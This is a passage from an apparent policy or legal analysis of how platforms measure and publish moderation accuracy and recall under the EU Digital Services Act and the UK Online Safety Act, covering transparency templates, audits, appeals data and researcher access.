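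*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, argues that appeals are more useful for setting a minimum on wrongful removals than for estimating their number. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so there were at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, regardless of who chose to appeal. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong. A platform that had promised at most 3% has missed its target, unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill.

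Their matching rule for missed posts is the one that helps measure evasion. Each post that the system left up but the platform removes after a user report is a confirmed false negative. Recall therefore cannot be higher than TP / (TP + confirmed reports). Suppose users in the second month of the example report 1,500 of the 4,562 missed posts and the platform confirms them all. Recall is then at most 5,438 / 6,938, or 78%. This limit is well above the true recall of 54%, but it disproves any claim that recall is still 87%, without requiring a random sample.

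This method works only if the platform counts every removal of rule-breaking posts of that kind, including those by other tools and teams, and judges the reported posts by the same rules and evidence as before. Even then, it can show that a system misses many posts but not that it misses few. There may be few reports because the system misses little, or because the people who understand a coded phrase enjoy reading it and don't report it.

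### The 70% figure for hate speech

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the largest published set of decisions about posts left up, covering Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 1,006 (70%). It judges posts by the platform's own rules, not by criminal law.

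The Centre avoids one possible distortion by leaving default decisions out of its overturn rates. Across all types of dispute, it made 7,378 default decisions in the user's favour because the platform did not supply the content. Including them would have raised its overall overturn rate that year from 59% to 88%.

The sample is still subject to selection bias, because a case reaches the Centre only if somebody notices a post and reports it, the platform leaves it up, and that person disputes the decision. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up came from three campaign groups that work on hate speech, and such groups have good reason to choose clear violations. The 70% error rate therefore applies only to disputed refusals to remove posts. The rate among all reported posts is probably lower, and the 70% figure doesn't measure how much hate speech the platforms miss overall.

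It is also a poor measure of evasion. The Centre sees a post only after a user has reported it to the platform, so the failure may lie in the review of the report and not in the detection software.

The individual cases are more informative than the rate. One of the three groups, digiQ, submitted hate speech in Slovak, most of which had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. The Centre found against the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. A platform that receives a series of such decisions still doesn't know its recall in Slovak, but it knows to draw its next random sample from Slovak content, and it can use the confirmed misses to train the people who will label that sample.

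## Publishing accuracy and error figures

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires every intermediary except micro and small firms to publish a report on any use it makes of automated content moderation. The report must describe the tools, specify their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and list the safeguards. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms to break the indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

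Neither Article defines an indicator of accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives more detail in a template, which very large platforms first used to report on July to December 2025. Other platforms, such as the chat app in the running example, will use it to report on their first full year by the end of February 2027.

### What goes into the template

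The template consists of a spreadsheet for numbers and a form for explanations. In the spreadsheet, a platform enters the accuracy, precision and recall of its automated tools, with separate rows for each type of system, such as each classifier. It must explain each indicator and justify choosing it in a context column. Very large platforms also report the figures by language. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the offending words are spoken and as English if they are in the subtitles. If only the images are offending, the language figures exclude the video.

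The platform must describe in the form how it calculated the indicators and the "input criteria" behind them. It may add other measures suggested in the instructions, including the miss rate. In a separate field, it must report a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as that content's share of all views. Where applicable, it must also estimate how many views such content gets before the platform acts.

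A report that leaves out part of the template without a specific and objective reason counts as incomplete. A platform may correct a published report if it marks the changes, explains them and keeps the old version public. For example, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced, on 1 April, a report the company had published on 27 February.

The regulation specifies no formula for any of these figures, though precision and recall have standard meanings. It also specifies no test set, which is a larger gap because each platform decides how many items to check, how to pick them, who labels them and how recent they must be.

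### Which misses count

A platform needs some count of the rule-breaking posts its software missed to calculate recall. But the regulation calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no literal sense because the software has by definition caught everything it removed. The platform therefore has to compare its removals with some wider set of rule-breaking posts, and the regulation doesn't specify which.

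A classifier's published recall can depend on how the platform counts misses. In September, the social network's fraud classifier removed 8,400 of an estimated 12,000 fake offers, a recall of 70%. The network estimated the total by reading a random sample of posts. If it had counted as misses only the offers that moderators later removed, and there were 100 of those, its recall would have been 8,400 out of 8,500, or 99%. That method leaves out disguised posts that nobody finds.

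### The first harmonised reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy and error figures that the eight largest social networks in the EU published in February 2026. Most are close to perfect, but some are very odd.

The three figures together also reveal something that the platforms did not have to state, which is how much of the test material broke the rules. Call that share v, and write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall. Misses make up v(1 − R) of the tested items, and wrongful removals make up vR(1 − P)/P. Together they are all the errors, or 1 − A, so:

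v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The calculation assumes that a platform measured all three on the same items. It is rough where a platform rounded to two decimals.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rule-breaking share of tested items (calculated) | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% | 24 languages |
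| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% | none |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value | by country |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% | by country |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% | by country |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% | by country |

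Meta's two services seem to have tested their tools on something like ordinary traffic, where violations are rare. This test is harder, and it is the one that can expose evasion. X, TikTok and Pinterest apparently used material that mostly broke the rules, which suggests that somebody had already found it. Facebook's recall of 52% therefore doesn't show that its software is worse than X's, which had a recall of 99%. Facebook may have measured more honestly. Its perfect accuracy score is consistent with its low recall, because lawful posts dominate the accuracy figure when violations are rare.

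YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% on users' content. Taken literally, this means its software misses 1,997 of every 2,000 violations. But YouTube also reported almost 30 million actions that it took against users' content on its own initiative in the same half-year, so an unusual definition of recall is a more likely explanation than near-total failure. Its reported accuracy of about 0.989 doesn't help decide between the two, because a system that removed nothing from the same test material would have scored about the same.

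Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, but on any single set of items, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 0.89. Perhaps Snapchat averaged over several tools or used different samples for different figures.

Platforms did worst on the language breakdown, the one part that the DSA itself prescribes. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content and used countries instead. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's breakdown inconsistently, as 22 languages in one passage and as countries in another. The accuracy of even a complete breakdown depends on the people who label the test posts. A Danish government centre found that Facebook and Instagram share one moderator who speaks Maltese, two who speak Latvian and three who speak Estonian (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*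 (2026)).

### What TikTok's 97.6% measures

TikTok's precision of 97.6% is the most quoted figure of the round. According to the trade news site Social Media Today, TikTok describes it as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct" and reports that it acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review.

That second number is identical to TikTok's recall. TikTok very probably divided the violations that software removed alone by all the violations it removed by any means, which would also explain why nearly everything in its test material broke the rules. If so, the 93.8% measures the share of removals that were automated, and the calculation leaves out posts that both the software and the moderators missed.

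Under this method, cutting human moderators raises the reported recall, because those who remain find fewer of the posts that the software missed. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and software alone made 94.1% of its removals, up from 93.8% (Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The cuts may not have caused that rise, but it shouldn't be read as better detection.

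Comparisons with earlier reports are also unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The later figure of 97.6% has a different name and may come from a different method, so the drop is not evidence that the software got worse.

Meta also publishes precision figures outside its DSA reports. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put "enforcement precision" at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, below the 96% and 97% in the EU template. Both pairs could be right, because the lower figures cover all removals worldwide, whereas the template covers only automated removals in the EU. A journalist or press officer could therefore make Meta's moderation look more or less accurate by choosing which pair to quote.

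All of these figures use the company's own judgement as the correct answer. Microsoft says explicitly in its report on the Bing search engine that human reviewers oversee the accuracy metrics using Bing's policies.

### Davy's critique and Facebook's reply

Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, argues that the DSA requires the wrong figures. He separates operational metrics, such as counts of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which require a person to judge whether the decisions were right. Software records what it did but not its mistakes, so operational data alone cannot be used to measure how good it is. Criminologists have a similar problem with unreported crime and use victim surveys to estimate it. Platforms are in a much better position because they can draw a sample from everything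 on the service.

He traces the problem to how the EU chose its metrics. In 2020 the Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily, and the DSA's final list closely resembles the options in that questionnaire, except for Article 15(1)(e). He calls the information platforms have published under that provision essentially meaningless.

Part of this is out of date, because the template now requires precision, recall and a measure of exposure that comes close to prevalence. Davy's complaint that Meta publishes no estimate of its own precision is also out of date. But he is right that the template doesn't define the metrics. The recall figures in the first round range from 0.0015 to 0.9996 and can't be compared as a result.

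In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied with the main counterargument, that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics. This is a real difficulty, since the two researchers who labelled the same Bluesky posts disagreed on 9% of them, and disagreement is probably worse for coded wording, which some reviewers understand and others don't. But it is a weak reason to publish nothing, because the reviewers' rate of disagreement could be published next to the metrics, and Facebook was already using such metrics internally.

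Companies' internal figures can differ greatly from the ones they publish. Davy points to leaked documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers, a kind of figure the spreadsheet has no field for. Meta responded that the documents gave a selective and distorted view.

### Checking the reports against the database

Outsiders cannot recalculate a platform's recall, but they can check whether it counts its own removals consistently by comparing its entries in the DSA Transparency Database with its half-yearly reports. The two should describe the same decisions, and the European Commission matched their categories so that people could compare them at scale (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

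Trujillo and colleagues made the comparison. They downloaded all 630 million explanations that the eight networks had sent to the database for the second half of 2025 and set them against the platforms' reports. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest agreed with themselves to within about 10%. The others did not:

- YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content, but the database had 170,000.
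- Snapchat reported 19.8 million, against 690,000 in the database.
- LinkedIn reported 4 million, against 150,000.
- X reported 20.9 million, and the database had none, because X sends it explanations only for illegal content.

A platform's report can also give a lower figure than its database entries. Snapchat's entries include 1.76 million actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, while its report has 2,961. The Danish centre noticed a similar mismatch between Snapchat's reports, where the count of notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 after the company moved to the template. The fall came from a change in how Snapchat counts, but a reader who saw only the two totals might think the problem had nearly vanished.

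The records of automation, which matter most for judging error rates, conflict as well. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no database entry as fully automated. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, had already found this contradiction. X marked almost every entry as involving no automation. The researchers consider this implausible because X made practically all the decisions on the day that users posted the content. A precision figure for "automated removals" is hard to interpret when a company's two public records conflict about which removals were automated.

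*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), by Tessa, Shahi, Trujillo and Cresci, re-examined the database and found that platforms had not fixed these problems by the time of the 2024 European Parliament election. The four Pisa studies share authors, so they are not quite independent, but the Danish centre reached a similar conclusion about the template. It found that Snapchat had put 91% of its own-initiative decisions in an unclear "other" category, Facebook 70% and Instagram 49%. A sudden drop in fraud removals can be a sign of evasion, but anyone looking for one would have only the remaining decisions to work with.

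Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparisons. A mismatch doesn't show which record is right or why they differ, since a platform may count a batch of decisions once in one place and item by item in the other. The method also can't find decisions that a platform left out of both records. It covers eight networks, and no marketplaces or search engines. Even perfect agreement would give no information about posts that stayed up. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), by Tessa, Amram, Monreale and Cresci, therefore proposes also checking the public figures against platforms' internal data. Only this last check could find posts that moderation missed, and it requires access to that data.

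### Error reports on scanning private messages

Another EU law, Regulation 2021/1232, made a temporary exception to the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications so that messaging and email providers could voluntarily scan private communications for child sexual abuse material. Providers that did so had to submit yearly reports that included error figures, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) gave them a standard form.

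The 2021 regulation requires providers to report the number and ratio of errors for each technology, defined as false positives, along with the error rate achieved and the steps taken to limit it. Providers don't have to report misses. This makes sense for a privacy law meant to protect innocent people whose family photographs end up in front of a reviewer, but the provider of a scanner that offenders had learned to evade completely could report an error rate of zero. In 2024 the EU extended the exception only to 3 April 2026, so any duty to report on scanning after that date depends on a further extension.

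### Transparency notices in the UK

Under section 77 of the OSA, Ofcom must send each categorised service a yearly notice specifying the content, format and deadline of its transparency report. The Act itself has no template. The first reports are due in 2027, and the social network and the chat app in the running example will each have to produce one.

Schedule 8 of the OSA lists the subjects from which Ofcom may choose, including how common illegal content is on the service, how far it spreads, how many users have probably encountered it, and the systems the provider uses to deal with it. The list does not set a method for calculating error rates, but Ofcom can specify one in the notice.

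Ofcom has an advantage over the Commission's approach because it can question one company about one weakness, such as what share of altered copies its hash matching catches, and require a random sample. Under the DSA template, every platform answers the same questions, which helps comparison, at least in theory. Ofcom may not use its power this way, however. If its notices require only totals, Britain would have the same problem that Davy describes.

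Unlike Article 15, the OSA also requires the provider to ensure that all the information in its transparency report is complete, and accurate in all material respects. If it does not, Ofcom can impose a penalty up to the OSA's usual maximum. Ofcom can also follow up with a formal demand for information. Anyone who responds with information they know to be materially false, or who is reckless about whether it is, commits a criminal offence.

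Article 74(2) of the DSA caps fines at 1% of worldwide turnover for very large platforms that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to the Commission's requests. A misleading transparency report instead breaches Articles 15 and 42, so the ordinary ceiling of 6% applies. For the social network, the maximum fine would be £600 million rather than £100 million.

### A good figure and an open weakness

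The social network has to publish its figures for July to December 2026 by the end of February 2027. If it uses its September sample, it will report an accuracy of 0.9988, a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.70. Readers won't be able to tell from those figures that nine in ten coded offers get through.

Publishing those figures would almost certainly be lawful. Neither Article 15 nor the template obliges a platform to list its known weaknesses, and the figures are true averages that the network measured in a defensible way. The language breakdown might reveal the problem, however. If 2,400 of September's 3,000 coded offers and 1,200 of the 9,000 plain ones were in Dutch or Polish, recall would be 37% in those two languages and 84% in the rest. A platform that reports on only seven languages could easily omit both, but that alone would breach Article 42(2)(c).

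The network could also count only the misses that its moderators later removed, and report a recall of 99%. The regulation doesn't forbid this method, and a company that described it clearly could argue that it had complied. But the regulation also requires the company to justify its choice of indicator, which is hard to do convincingly when it already has a recall estimate of 70% from a random sample. If it published the 99% without explaining the method, it would probably be in breach, because it would be giving readers a figure that it knew to be false. It would probably also be in breach if it took a recall figure from an old test set with no coded offers in it and presented it as the result for a period in which they were common.

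A platform may cut security details from its published risk assessment, but this exemption does not cover accuracy and error figures. It hardly needs to, even if the platform worries that publishing them would help attackers, because fraudsters cannot learn which words evade moderation from a recall of 37% in Dutch and Polish.

Even a lawful figure gives the network little protection elsewhere. Its risk assessment contains the results of the random sample, so a published 99% would give the Commission reason to ask why the figures differ. In the UK, the network's position would depend on the wording of Ofcom's notice. If the notice asks what share of fraudulent posts the network detects, a reply of 99% would clearly be inaccurate in a material respect.

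## Independent audits of moderation systems

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to have their compliance independently audited at least once a year. The auditor may examine internal records, such as the network's random sample, and should notice the gap between 99% and 70% before the Commission does. Smaller services, including the chat app in the running example, have no such duty.

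### Who audits, and what follows

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, within limits set by Article 37(3) of the DSA. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. While the DSA was still a proposal, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) warned that auditors might reach positive conclusions to protect their consulting contracts.

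The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed audit rules and interprets the ban on auditors providing other services broadly, so even a one-off test of a platform's moderation counts. A specialist firm that a network hired last spring to attack its classifier cannot audit the network this year, although the accountants who audit its finances can. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, finds that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits.

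The audit covers all the platform's due diligence duties under the DSA, from terms of service to risk mitigation, and any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. "Positive with comments" still means the platform complied, and the comments may concern only its benchmarks or improvements that would not change the conclusion.

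If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and sets out what it has done instead to deal with any non-compliance. A negative opinion does not itself lead to a fine.

The platform sends these reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit. As with risk assessments, it may cut sensitive passages, but the Commission expects it to black them out visibly, so readers should be able to see that an auditor wrote about a weakness even if they can't read the details.

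### What the 2024 rules require

The auditor must reach each conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. To decide how much evidence is enough, it first estimates the audit risk, the chance that it will reach the wrong conclusion. This has three parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the service and the duty themselves. It is high for fraud moderation because fraudsters adapt.
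- Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error in what it tells the auditor. It is high if, say, the platform tests its classifier only on last year's posts.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses the error, perhaps because its sample is too small or its reviewers don't understand the coded wording.

Article 10(5) requires less testing than it first appears to. An auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, the measures by which the platform monitors and ensures its own compliance. To judge compliance itself, the auditor must always analyse the available information, but has to run tests only if it has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The network's monthly review by the head of fraud operations is clearly an internal control, so the auditor must test it. It is less clear whether the classifier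 is also a control. If it is only a mitigation measure, the auditor may be able to rely on the network's records of how well it works.

The regulation mentions adversarial testing once, in recital 30. There it is listed, along with independently reproducing accuracy figures, as an example of the tests that audits of algorithmic systems should include. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties, and no binding article requires an auditor to try to evade moderation.

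An auditor may still find it hard to avoid testing when a weakness is known. Outside evidence can raise reasonable doubts, and Article 10(4) mentions reports by the European Board for Digital Services. The Board's July 2026 report describes evasion across nearly every kind of illegal content. An auditor might dismiss that report as too general to cast doubt on one platform, but a vendor's letter about the platform's own classifier would be hard to dismiss on that ground.

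Article 14 requires the auditor to compare how the platform addressed a risk before and after it introduced a mitigation measure. Article 10(6) requires the auditor to assess whether information the platform must publish contains material errors or omissions that could make it misleading. An auditor who found the network's 70% estimate in its files would therefore have to question a published recall of 99%.

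### Testing one claim

Suppose the network's audit covers July 2026 to June 2027, and the network tells the auditor that its fraud controls now stop 80% of coded investment offers. The auditor could test this claim in four ways.

| Procedure | When the 2024 rules require it | What it can reveal about evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the monthly reviews took place and led to action | Always | Whether anyone was watching the catch rate |
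| Check the network's own samples and calculations | Always, in some form | Arithmetical errors, or a misleading way of counting misses |
| Draw and label a new random sample | If the auditor has doubts or considers it necessary | Disguises already in use, if the reviewers recognise them |
| Run newly disguised posts through the system | If the auditor has doubts or considers it necessary | Disguises that fraudsters have not yet tried |

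A new sample needs to be large. A sample of 40,000 posts about money would probably contain about 30 coded offers. If the network stopped 21 of them, or 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 83%, so the auditor could not reject the claim of 80%. With 160,000 posts, 120 coded offers and the same 70% catch rate, the range narrows to between 61% and 77%, and the claim is almost certainly wrong. Labelling that many posts would take about 1,300 hours at thirty seconds each, but the auditor could save time by sampling more heavily from Dutch and Polish posts, which contain most of the coded offers.

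For the adversarial test, the auditor's linguists could write offers in new coded wording and submit them to a copy of the system. The network must give the auditor access to its testing environments. The auditor would also need realistic test accounts, because the control that the network added in October depends on the age of the account, and a copy that processes only text would not test it. Posting the offers on the live service would be more realistic, but it could expose real users to them.

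If the catch rate is really 70%, the network has missed its own target. That isn't automatically a breach, because Article 35 does not require platforms to meet the targets they set themselves. The improvement is also large, since the classifier caught only 10% of coded offers in September. I expect many auditors would choose "positive with comments", though a negative conclusion would also be defensible. If the network had set its target at 60%, the same performance would have met it, and the auditor could have commented that the target was too low.

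Under Article 8(7), an auditor who finds that the network failed to comply for a limited period, such as the month between the vendor's letter and the October control, must document this even if the network fixed the weakness and complied for the rest of the year.

### Results of the audit rounds

The platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and their second in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work. According to Compact (2026), 18 of the 19 first-round reports contained at least one negative conclusion, and Wikipedia's was the exception. Of the 23 second-round reports, 19 had a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, an adult video site, received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook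 and Instagram received no overall opinion.

One failed duty leads to a negative overall opinion, so the results for individual duties are more informative. KPMG found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% of the total. These figures seem to leave out duties on which the auditor withheld a conclusion, since the positive and negative shares add up to 100%. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on some of X's risk duties. X's second auditor, BDO, withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating. Negative conclusions can therefore drop out of the total even if the platform has not improved.

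Content moderation and transparency reporting were among the weakest areas. The table shows the share of negative conclusions on the main duties.

| Duty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Process reports diligently and on time (Article 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
| Give users reasons for restrictions (Article 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
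| Tell users the outcome of complaints (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (Article 22(1)) | 0% | 23% |
| Stop processing reports from people who often send unfounded ones (Article 23(2)) | 15% | 25% |
| Publish the general transparency report (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
| Publish the extra figures required of online platforms (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% |
| Publish the extra figures required of very large platforms (Article 42(2)) | 31% | 14% |

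Most of these failures are fairly easy to find in a platform's records, such as a notification that arrived late or did not explain how to appeal. None of them shows how much illegal content the software missed. The findings on Article 23 are the most closely related to evasion, because KPMG reports that some platforms lacked the technology to track repeat offenders or looked for them in only a few categories of illegal content.

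Auditors were milder on mitigation, the duty most relevant to a known weakness. KPMG's percentages for Article 35(1) in 2025 correspond to seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four withheld. KPMG says the main gaps were in linking mitigation measures to measurable controls and in documenting the reasons and timelines for them.

Some audit conclusions on accuracy figures look too generous. According to KPMG, auditors gave "positive with comments" conclusions on Article 15 even though they noted that the reports lacked accuracy and error indicators for automated tools. Article 15(1)(e) requires those indicators, so a platform that omits them has not complied. Perhaps the platforms had published some indicators, but too few. Auditors also found that some published figures did not match the platforms' internal data, and that some platforms had not broken accuracy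 down by language.

Auditors vary in how much they disclose about their tests. KPMG found that some reports included a table of methods, while others did not consistently specify the approach for each duty. The second audit of X's service, published by X (2025), has an appendix listing the auditor's test procedures with their "nature, timing and results". The first audit of YouTube, published by Google (2024), has an attachment listing the company's own "determinations of compliance" for each provision, from Article 11 to Article 42. As in financial auditing, management asserts that it complies and the auditor then examines the assertion. This approach works better for a duty to publish a report every six months than for a duty to moderate effectively.

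Some platforms had not published their third-round audits by 1 December 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so any count of negative conclusions would be incomplete. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and found it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. These audits should be the first to cover the harmonised transparency reports of February 2026, so auditors should have had to examine the strange recall figures in them. The Commission designated Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT in August 2026, and their first audits are not due until about the end of 2027.

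### Criticisms and replies

X's change of auditor is the best-known example of the problem with letting platforms choose their auditors. In the first round, FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. Among other things, it found gaps in X's assessment of how its content moderation affects systemic risks. X declined to implement the recommendations, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI, and then hired BDO. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one, but acknowledges that the DSA does not require platforms to keep the same auditor and that other EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

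BDO withheld its conclusions under guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The guidance advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditors have not seen. Missing evidence does lower an auditor's confidence, but auditors never see everything, and the standard is reasonable assurance. Albert suspects that the real reason is fear of legal liability. The DSA allows an auditor to explain why it could not reach an opinion, but the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that an investigation is a valid reason for not reaching one. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally responded. Under this practice, the network could lose its independent check on fraud moderation just when the Commission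 starts to suspect a problem.

Critics object that platforms write their own benchmarks, and the Commission's rules are partly responsible. Auditors must define their criteria using the benchmarks that the platform supplies, because the DSA's wording is often too general to test directly. The Commission responds that auditors can comment on poor benchmarks, drawing on its guidance, the Board's reports and court decisions. This helps only if the auditor knows of a better benchmark, and nobody has published one for detecting disguised content. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) treats the disclosure of platforms' benchmarks as useful, and disclosure at least lets outsiders challenge them.

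Albert's main objection is that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process, not whether it worked. For example, three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none said that a particular feature should have had one. The Commission's rules already call for more, including the before-and-after comparison in Article 14, and audits are only one of its sources of information. But neither fact explains why ten of the 23 platforms received only comments on mitigation in 2025.

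Evidence from outside the audits suggests that better tests were possible. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared the 2025 risk assessments of Snap and YouTube with evidence from lawsuits in the United States. It found that both companies could measure risks and evaluate safety measures internally, yet published little evidence that those measures reached users or worked. Auditors may demand such internal data. AI Forensics' *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency* (2026) reports that Snapchat's public archive of adverts was unavailable 99.7% of the time during a test in April 2026. Snapchat's 2025 audit had reached no negative conclusions. The archive may have broken after the audit period, but the test shows how much an outsider can learn by trying to use a system.

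### Skilled person reports in the UK

The OSA does not require yearly audits. Ofcom decides when to investigate a provider's systems and what to ask. It can demand information under section 100, including by requiring a provider to run a test or demonstration of its systems while Ofcom watches remotely.

Under section 104, Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", someone it considers suitably expert. The report can examine a possible breach, or assess the risk of one and how to reduce it. Ofcom can appoint the skilled person itself or require the provider to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved, so the provider cannot choose a sympathetic auditor. The provider must assist the skilled person and, as in the EU, pay for the work. Ofcom must obtain such a report before issuing a Technology Notice.

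Ofcom's power to obtain a skilled person's report could be considerably more useful than an Article 37 audit for examining a known weakness. Ofcom could have a specialist spend the whole budget on one question, such as how many altered copies get past a provider's hash matching. But most providers will probably go years without such a report, and the Act does not require Ofcom to publish the ones it gets.

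Ofcom can also do the checking itself, as it did when it pressed Snapchat to redo its risk assessment. *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) reports that a first revision did not resolve Ofcom's concerns. Ofcom published it in January, weeks after Snapchat's EU audit, which had no negative conclusions. The two reviews do not contradict each other because they covered different documents under different laws.

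### What researchers could test

Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers request the internal data they need to measure what moderation missed. The regulator in the country where the platform is established vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide access for research into systemic risks or how well the platform's mitigation measures work. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and KPMG found that platforms received no such requests during the 2025 audit period.

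To audit the network, a team of Dutch linguists could request a random sample of Dutch posts about money from each month of 2026, with the classifier's score for each post and any action the network took. They could label the posts themselves and calculate recall separately for plain and coded wording. They could also measure how long a new coded phrase circulates before the classifier starts catching it, which no transparency report shows. If phrases typically last three months and retraining takes four, the classifier will usually learn a phrase only after people have stopped using it.

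Researchers could also test hash matching by counting how many uploads fell just outside the matching limit and how many of those were altered copies of listed images. They could not examine child abuse images themselves, so they would need counts from the platform or from a body that may lawfully review them.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no right to run their own disguised posts through the classifier. Posts that the platform has deleted may be missing from the data, which would make precision harder to measure than recall. A platform can object that access would create significant security vulnerabilities, and might well do so if researchers ask for scores close to its threshold. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, such as letting the researchers analyse the scores on its secure servers.

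## Responding when a weakness is discovered

Neither the DSA nor the OSA sets out a procedure for a platform that learns users are evading its moderation. Platforms have to put one together from their duties on individual posts, risk assessments and safety measures. The law does not require some of the steps a competent engineer would take.

### How weaknesses come to light

Most warnings come from users, who report one post at a time. In the running example, the social network received 212 user reports of coded investment offers in August and September. Its moderators could have handled each one correctly without noticing that the posts used the same wording. The DSA requires a platform to decide on each report, but not to look for patterns across reports.

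Trusted flaggers are expert organisations that a national regulator has approved to report illegal content. Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with their notices first and without undue delay. Each flagger must publish a yearly report that breaks its notices down by platform, type of content and the action the platform took. These reports might expose a platform that kept rejecting notices about content disguised in a particular way. In the UK, Ofcom's Codes recommend that large services at risk of fraud keep a dedicated reporting channel for bodies such as the police and the Financial Conduct Authority.

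Researchers are better placed to see a pattern if they can get the data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The barriers left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Researchers can use such data to show that a disguise exists, but will struggle to show how common it is.

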